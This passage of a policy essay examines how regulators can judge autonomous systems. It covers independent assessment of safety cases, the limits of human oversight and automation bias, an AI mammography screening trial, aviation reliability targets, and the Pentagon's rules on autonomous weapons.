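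Auditing the company addresses part of this problem, because auditors can check whether people do what the documents describe. As the Alliance points out, however, good procedures don't guarantee any particular level of safety. A regulator needs to examine both the vehicle and the company. A company could follow all of its procedures and still build a shuttle that brakes too late, and even a sound safety case will go out of date if nobody at the company reads the incident reports.

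### Who should assess it

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal regulator mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The draft global regulation required an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The options differ in what the assessor knows and whom she depends on:

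| Assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The team that built the vehicle** | Knows it best | Wants it approved, and may share the designers' blind spots |
| **A separate team in the same company** | Has full access without having designed the vehicle | Works for an employer that profits from approval |
| **An outside firm that the maker hires** | Can draw on experience with other makers | May want the maker's business again |
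| **A government authority** | Has no financial stake in the sale | May lack specialists, and depends on what the maker discloses |

The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are separate from the project, because outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets. This is reasonable for routine software changes, which may be too frequent for an outside firm to review individually. It is less convincing for a first approval, when a mistake could put a whole fleet of unsafe vehicles on the road. Consumer Reports argues that without independent assessment, safety cases would amount to "unreviewed self-attestations", and suggests that the agency could evaluate them itself or require outside experts to do so.

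An outside assessor is not independent if the maker can choose her, pay her and replace her with someone more lenient. The authority could instead choose the assessor and bill the maker. She would need the right to see the test records as well as the finished argument and to order her own tests, and she would have to keep the maker's information confidential. The rules should also settle who is liable if she approves a case and the vehicle then hurts someone, which the Alliance says the draft left unclear. An assessor with no liability has little reason to be strict, but few qualified people would take the job if they could be liable for every crash. Making her liable for careless work, while the maker stays responsible for the vehicle, would avoid both problems.

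## Deciding what a human must still do

A safety case sometimes counts a person among the safeguards. The maker accepts that its system will make mistakes and argues that a trained operator or official will catch them. A regulator should ask for evidence of this, as it would for a technical safeguard such as brakes, because people often can't catch such mistakes.

### Four roles

A person can approve each action before the system takes it, supervise the system and step in, review its work afterwards, or handle appeals. The roles make different demands:

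| Role | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve each action**, such as signing every refusal of benefits | Enough to read the file before each decision | The evidence in the file as well as the system's recommendation | Deciding the case without the system | To say no without a penalty for slowing the queue |
| **Supervise and intervene**, such as watching driverless cars from a support centre | Enough warning to understand the situation and act | A live view, and an alarm when the system nears its limits | Spotting trouble after hours in which nothing happens | To stop the system at once |
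| **Review afterwards**, such as rechecking a sample of decisions | Days or weeks, as long as the harm is still reversible | Records of what the system received, what it did and what followed | Seeing patterns across many cases | To reopen decisions and suspend the system |
| **Handle appeals** from people the system has affected | As long as the case needs, but before the claimant loses her home | The reasons for the decision, and any new evidence from the claimant | Knowing the law and listening | To replace the decision |

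People can't react fast enough to fill some of these roles. A taxi at 35 mph travels about 156 metres in ten seconds, so a remote supervisor who needs that long to understand a scene can help a stranded car but can't step in quickly enough to keep a moving one from hitting a pedestrian.

Even when decisions aren't urgent, the people who review them may have too many to check. The main trial court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, most of them against people who never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The study's research assistants took 14 minutes. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted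 judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it. The court had reviewed these cases without AI, so human approval was already a weak safeguard.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions. An exhausted official fails the condition of self-control, and one whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may fail that of fitting intentions.

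### What the law requires

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads this as requiring a person in each decision. The AI Act's oversight article instead requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which they can do without reviewing every case. The paper argues that good supervision may protect people better than having an official approve everything with barely a glance.

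Under the Act, the maker must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system, and to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that a separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

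US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. Adding a human overseer doesn't change the classification. AI used to decide eligibility for federal benefits counts as high-impact unless the agency documents why it is not.

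For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects
- monitor it in use
- train its operators
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had to document by April 2026 that they did all this, or stop using the AI. But small pilots are exempt, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency also largely decides what "suitable" oversight means. The rule on accepting risk is more demanding. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and then a named person must sign to accept the risk.

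### Whether people can do what the rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", a word that also remains undefined in debates about autonomous weapons. Green concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

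An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Human discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" involvement is supposed to include understanding the system, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

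An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is part of why human oversight is difficult.

Green also objects that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use scores that are not allowed to change any sentence. If they are allowed to, the court needed to decide whether they were good enough.

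### Automation bias and matched reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A person may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Experience only partly protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82% to 46%.

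Warning people about an AI's bias may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as often as the first group did. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

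Telling people to be more suspicious of everything would lead them to reject good advice. The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people's reliance on a machine should match what it can do. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 99% of them right. It is right on 99.6% of the 95,000 claims from employees but only 88% of the 5,000 from self-employed people. An official who trusts it equally on both groups has the right level of trust on average but relies on it too much for self-employed people's claims.

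To do better, officials need to know when to doubt the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but AI advice is seldom wrong in half of all cases in practice, and a wrong rating could also mislead people.

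### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits official does.

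The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. One study they cite used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review helps least where the AI is much better than the reviewer.

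Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. For an October 2026 update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read 420 papers on generative AI, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that could reflect other differences between the studies.

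Trials with professionals show that results depend on how people and algorithms work together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in an American child-protection agency, where teams of social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of 4,681 referrals, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the scores. The score drew on a family's history, and the teams' notes suggest that it let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse, but they could not test this directly because leaving the decision to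 it was neither legal nor practical.

This is good evidence against the view that human judgement only adds noise. Those workers knew things that the algorithm didn't, and they discussed each case in a group of about five. People who know less are easier to mislead. Nava, which developed a chatbot that explains benefit rules, describes a trial with 125 caseworkers. Without suggestions, they answered 49% of the test questions correctly. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, but incorrect suggestions cut accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds.

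It also helps if people can check the advice quickly. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that links each recommendation to the relevant passage in the file. In their trial, 66 law students were 6% more accurate and 26% faster with it. The students had more time than court staff do, so the trial doesn't show how carefully an attorney with four minutes would read the passages.

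### When review adds errors

The imaginary benefits system makes 1,000 errors in its 100,000 decisions. If a reviewer checks every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, she fixes 300 errors but adds 1,980 (2% of 99,000), so the total rises to 2,680. This happens because correct decisions outnumber errors 99 to 1, so wrongly overturning even 2% of them adds more errors than she fixes.

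Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of errors she catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the system is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors, review helps only if she overturns fewer than about 0.3% of its correct decisions, or one in 330. Even if she caught every error, she could overturn no more than about 1% of the correct decisions. If she catches 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions, review helps only when the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

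An agency can change the result by changing the job:

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She reviews everything** | 1,000 | 300 | 1,980 | 2,680 |
| **She overturns only 0.2% of correct decisions** | 1,000 | 300 | 198 | 898 |
| **A colleague must confirm each change**, and accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad | 1,000 | 270 | 198 | 928 |
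| **She reviews only the self-employed** | 1,000 | 180 | 88 | 908 |
| **She reviews everything, but the system is wrong 10% of the time** | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 8,800 |

Reviewing only self-employed claims is probably the agency's best option of these. Spending four minutes on each of 100,000 claims takes about 6,700 hours. In 5,000 hours, staff could spend a full hour on each self-employed claim and would probably catch more than 30% of the errors.

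The table gives every error the same weight, but wrongly depriving a family of its rent money does more harm than one overpayment by the treasury. Suppose that all 100,000 decisions are refusals, and the reviewer can only turn a refusal into an award. She then pays 300 people who were owed money and 1,980 who were not. Her review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 6.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

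### Dignity, appeals and blame

Some people defend human oversight for reasons beyond accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, finds three arguments in the literature: people can correct errors, they can be held accountable when a machine can't, and they can respond with empathy to individual circumstances.

The argument from empathy shows that the arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. The system applies the deadline correctly, but an official with discretion excuses her. A test that used the system's rule as the right answer would count this as overturning a correct decision. Some of the 1,980 could be cases like hers, so an agency has to decide what counts as a correct decision before it can measure how well its reviewers perform.

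But a claimant gains no dignity from an official who signs her refusal without reading it. The dignity argument supports giving the decision to someone with time to listen and power to change the outcome, which describes an appeals officer better than a reviewer with four minutes. Appeals also offer a better ratio of errors fixed to errors added. If 2,000 people appeal and 500 of them received a wrong decision, a reviewer who again corrects 30% of wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2% of right ones would fix 150 errors and add 30. However, many people who have been wronged never appeal. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore also recheck a sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

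Accountability is the hardest of the three to defend. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame for not investigating properly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give detectives that system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

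Having a human to blame helps only if that person could have prevented the harm. A reviewer should answer for carelessness when she had the time and information to judge a case, and the agency's leaders should answer for the workload, the system's accuracy and the decision to buy it. The American rule that someone must sign for the risk helps with this if that person is senior enough. Green would go further and require agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval from the public or an elected body before adopting it. This would be slow, and a city council may not understand the evidence, but it would record the decision to adopt the system before anyone could blame a clerk for the harm.

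### Testing the person and the system together

The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) proposed that the AI Act require tests of whether human oversight works, and that nobody rely on oversight that fails those tests. The final Act requires effective oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective.

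Green suggests experimenting first with laypeople, which is cheap and reveals obvious problems, and then with the professionals who will do the job. For the benefits system, a regulator could take past claims for which a panel has established the right answers, and compare the accuracy of officials alone, the system alone, and officials using the system. All three results are necessary. Without the result for the system alone, an agency could show that the system had improved its officials' decisions but miss that the system was more accurate without them.

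The test should also match the conditions of the job. The earlier hiring-tool example had five planted mistakes in every 50 applications, but people who see an error in one case in ten will stay more alert than those who see one in a hundred. A realistic test might give 40 officials 250 claims each, at their usual pace, with 100 errors among the 10,000. If they caught 30, the true detection rate would probably be between about 20% and 40%. The 9,900 correct decisions would give a much more precise estimate of how often officials wrongly overturn a decision, which matters more here.

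After approval, the agency can keep adding test claims with known errors to the queue, as long as no real claimant depends on the result. It should also record how often officials override the system, and for which groups of claimants. The override rate may fall because the system has improved or because officials have stopped checking it, and the test claims help the agency tell which has happened.

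When a test shows that human review isn't catching enough errors, the remedy depends on the cause. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can detect them, and the available interventions are effective. If the file doesn't contain the fact that would reveal an error, training won't help, but calling the claimant might. If officials spot errors but let them pass because overriding takes 20 minutes of paperwork, the agency should change that process. If nothing raises the catch rate enough, the agency can keep its appeals officers, but the safety case has to show that the system is accurate enough without human review.

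## Medicine, aviation and weapons: where the criteria change

Every regulator deciding whether to trust an autonomous system has to define a task, set a threshold, test and monitor. The evidence available at each step and the appropriate threshold vary greatly between domains. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim can reopen the file and pay late, but an army can't undo the harm when its weapon hits the wrong building, and may never learn that it made a mistake.

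| | Driving | Medicine | Aviation | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do the people at risk consent?** | Riders do, but other road users don't | Patients usually can refuse, if they know that software is involved | Passengers do, but people on the ground don't | Civilians and enemy soldiers don't, and the army's own soldiers follow orders |
| **How soon do errors come to light?** | Within seconds for a crash | Sometimes years later, when a missed disease causes symptoms | Quickly, and investigators study each accident in detail | Often never, if nobody can inspect the site |
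| **Can anyone undo an error?** | Rarely after a serious crash, but a confused car can often stop | Often, if a second reader or a later test catches it in time | Sometimes, if the crew has time to recover, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air | Not after a strike |
| **Does an opponent adapt?** | Seldom, apart from pranksters and hackers | No, a tumour doesn't study the software | Seldom, apart from hackers and people who jam satellite signals | Yes, constantly |
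| **Are controlled trials possible?** | In principle, but deaths are too rare to compare | Yes | In simulators, but not for catastrophes | In exercises, but not in a real war |

Slow feedback and irreversible harm are reasons to demand more evidence before approval, because a regulator can't count on noticing a mistake in time to correct it. An opponent who adapts creates a different problem, because evidence that was sound last month may no longer describe how the system performs.

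### Medicine: what a randomised trial adds

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The software sent the scans it rated as higher risk to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

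| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Sensitivity:** share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| **Specificity:** share of healthy women whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers and raised no more false alarms, about 790 in each group. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that AI prevented them. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The protocol had set the largest acceptable increase at 20%, so the researchers could conclude, by a narrow margin, that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure.

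A test on stored images could not have established even that much, because it would have measured the software alone. The trial measured the software together with the radiologists who used it. In the experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate, and nobody could have predicted from the software's accuracy whether something similar would happen in a busy clinic. Whatever harm wrong suggestions did in the trial, the radiologists and software together still found a larger share of the cancers.

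Random assignment also avoids most disputes about the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers had to adjust for where its cars drove and for unreported crashes, and critics can dispute each adjustment. In the trial, chance decided which women were screened with AI, so the two groups should have been alike in age, health and even factors nobody measured. The researchers also followed women whose scans looked clear, so they could count cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed. A test set limited to moles that doctors chose to remove leaves out any cancers among the moles they didn't remove.

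The sensitivity figures need careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers were diagnosed between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Since the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the extra cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer early may save a woman's life, but if it would never have caused symptoms, she is exposed to treatment she didn't need. Longer follow-up would be needed to tell how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

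There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive results, not as tests of whether AI caused them.

The trial doesn't settle whether anyone should use the software without a radiologist. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the results don't show what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring ones. The trial's records could give a first estimate. Suppose a single radiologist read 40,000 low-scoring scans and found 30 cancers. Without her, the clinic would have missed those 30. But she may have read these scans less carefully because the software had rated them low-risk, so the true number of cancers could be higher.

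A second trial could settle the question by randomly assigning low-scoring scans to be read by one radiologist or none. It would be ethical only if the first estimate was low enough and the women knew that software alone might read their scans. Until then, the evidence supports replacing one of the two radiologists for some scans, but not both, just as evidence for using software to order an X-ray queue doesn't support using it to send patients home.

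The result may not transfer fully to other countries either. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, and a missed cancer has more time to grow in a country that screens less often. In countries where one radiologist normally reads each scan, the software would have no second reader to replace. The trial also tested the software as it was in 2021 and 2022, and makers change their products, sometimes under plans that a regulator has approved in advance.

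### Aviation: one failure in a billion hours

Catastrophic failures of airliner systems are far too rare to study in a trial like the Swedish one. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. European and American guidance for large airliners allows each type of catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours.

The figure came out of the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Engineers decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance among them:

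1 / 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

The target therefore began as an "at least as good" rule, like the French railway engineers' GAMAB, and the 100 was a convenient guess.

Testing can't show that an aircraft meets the target. By the zero-failure formula, it would take about three billion hours without a failure, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate them. Engineers instead combine parts that they can test. If a flight computer fails once per 100,000 hours, about 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to show it. If the aircraft carries two such computers and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

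1 / 100,000 × 1 / 100,000 = 1 / 10,000,000,000,

which is ten times better than the target. But suppose that one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both computers, such as a lightning strike. Both would then fail together about once per ten million hours, 100 times too often. The case for safety depends mostly on independence, so designers separate the wiring and power supplies, and sometimes buy the two computers from different makers. The guidance also prohibits designs in which any single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

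Running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against errors in the software, because both copies will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. For software, aviation authorities largely examine how the developers worked instead of asking for a probability of failure. The developers break each requirement into smaller ones, trace those to particular parts of the code, and test each part. This process has to be stricter when the consequences of a failure are worse. A strict process makes mistakes less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much.

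Machine learning breaks the chain from requirement to code. A program trained to find a runway in a camera image has no line of code that an inspector could match to "recognise a wet runway at night". In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), explains that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and the way it learned. "Learning assurance" therefore applies the scrutiny that developers used to give to code to the data and the training. For the runway finder, a developer would have to:

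- define the conditions in which it will operate, such as the types of runway, light and weather
- show that the training images cover those conditions and that people labelled them correctly
- test it on airports that were not in the training data
- check that glare, a dirty lens or other small disturbances don't mislead it
- watch for a fall in performance once aircraft are using it.

This would catch many serious faults, such as a model trained on very few images of snow, but it wouldn't be enough to reach the target of one failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose tests show that the runway finder goes badly wrong on no more than one approach in 10,000, with one approach per flight hour. The designer could add an independent check, such as a comparison with the aircraft's satellite position, that catches 999 of every 1,000 errors. Together they would fail on one approach in ten million,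 still 100 times too often if such a failure would be catastrophic. A pilot looking out of the window could supply the missing factor of 100, but fog can block the view of both the pilot and the camera. So for the most dangerous functions, machine learning can meet the target only if other parts of the aircraft make up most of the difference.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how heavily people rely on a tool's output. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but it does need it if its output goes straight into safety-related work. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

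### Where the European aviation rules stand

The AI Act leaves the requirements for aircraft to aviation law, where the detailed rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published draft general specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists only the first proposal.

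EASA sorts aviation AI into levels. At Level 1 the software assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the new rules on guidance for Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released the first draft guidance for Level 3 in June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Europe is therefore furthest along with rules for AI that a pilot or controller can still correct. This order is sensible because errors in those systems are less likely to be catastrophic, but a company that wants to fly passengers without a pilot has only draft guidance to design to.

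### Weapons: the argument that soldiers can't trust them

A weapon, unlike an aircraft in bad weather, faces an opponent who searches for whatever makes it fail. Suppose a weapon mistakes a tank for a lorry once in 10,000 tests. If the enemy discovers that a certain tarpaulin causes the mistake and puts one on every tank, the weapon may then misidentify nearly all of them. The zero-failure formula doesn't help here because it assumes a constant failure rate.

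In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks ask when soldiers could trust such a weapon. They mean one that selects and attacks targets without an operator, responds to changing circumstances and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To trust a tool, a soldier needs only to know what it will do. It has to be predictable and reliable in familiar conditions. Roff and Danks call this "thin" trust.
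2. An autonomous weapon of this kind can do new things even in familiar conditions, and war keeps producing unfamiliar ones that no training could cover. It won't be predictable enough for thin trust.
3. Soldiers face the same problem with one another and solve it with "thick" trust. A soldier who understands a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions knows why he acts, and can rely on him in a situation that neither has met before.
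4. Soldiers are unlikely to know why an autonomous weapon acts, and it may not have anything like human reasons. The way armies now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them doesn't build that understanding.
5. So soldiers currently have no good way to trust such a weapon, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can trust it.

Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which an army might have to combine. One soldier could act as the weapon's handler, as with military dogs. The whole unit could train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The army could also change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands what they are for and how they behave.

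The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a weapon can be unpredictable in detail and still predictable in the ways that matter. A warship's crew may not know which incoming missile an automatic gun will shoot first, but they can know that it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship, and only while it is switched on. This objection is good for weapons with narrow tasks in places without civilians, but much weaker for a drone searching for fighters in a town. Limits on area and time would restrict where and when the drone operates, but it would still have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognize when a fighter was surrendering.

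A philosopher who agreed with Ryan that machines can't be trusted would object to the third premise. On that view, thick trust in a weapon would be a mistake, and studying its "values" could help a soldier only by improving predictions of what it will do next. An engineer would want to test those predictions like any others. If understanding the weapon doesn't improve predictions, it is hard to see how it could justify sending the weapon into battle.

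The remedies might also make soldiers trust the weapon without making it more trustworthy. Months with a dog teach its handler about a temperament that will be much the same tomorrow, whereas a weapon's software can change overnight. Months of successful exercises might also leave a unit confident in a machine that has never faced a determined enemy. Having the weapon explain its choices might not help, since explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Joint training is still worth doing if it includes failures and attempts at deception, so that soldiers learn when not to rely on the weapon.

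Roff and Danks's argument also covers only the soldiers on the weapon's own side. Nearby civilians have never trained with the weapon and have no handler to ask about it. Even if the proposed remedies worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much risk to those civilians was acceptable.

Their argument is strongest as a point about evidence. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave in the conditions where an army wants to use it, tests in easier conditions don't justify relying on it there.

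### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override them. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense and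 other reporters on its release.

Most of what the directive does is assign people to check things. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part both times. Among other things, they verify that:

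- the weapon keeps to the time, area and other limits that the commander intends, and otherwise breaks off the attack or asks an operator
- trained operators can understand its controls and switch its functions on and off
- it works against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone is monitoring changes in its use and surroundings that could cause failures.

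The first of these is an operating limit with a fallback, much like a driverless taxi's. The tests against countermeasures and the rapid reprogramming are needed because the enemy adapts. If the enemy finds a tarpaulin that defeats the weapon, the number of days needed to fix it matters most, and a failure rate measured before the war is little guide to that.

The directive also counts decoys, jamming and other enemy action as causes of failure. A weapon that hits a bus because an enemy deceived it has failed under this definition, whereas a carmaker might blame a crash caused by a vandal on the vandal. The directive's goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, and it states that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. It gives no figure for these levels but makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing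 minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The largest exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. This fits the reply to Roff and Danks about narrow tasks. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, setting or expected countermeasures change substantially. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in a war, when commanders have the least time to notice problems the reviews would have found.

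These requirements may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. An annual review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but it also gives each administration regular chances to loosen the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the definition so that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it counts as a weapon system. Otherwise, reviewers could examine a drone thoroughly and overlook the software that chose its target.

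The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. A maker's ability to halt its fleet of driverless taxis is a safeguard, but a soldier in combat has good reason to see the same ability as a danger. Removing it, however, leaves only the military able to stop a faulty weapon. The issue had already caused a dispute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

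A Senate committee responded in June with a bill that would write the reviews into law. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. These records and reports would help with the lack of feedback on errors, one of the worst problems in the comparison table. The bill repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't detail what that judgement would look like. It would give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

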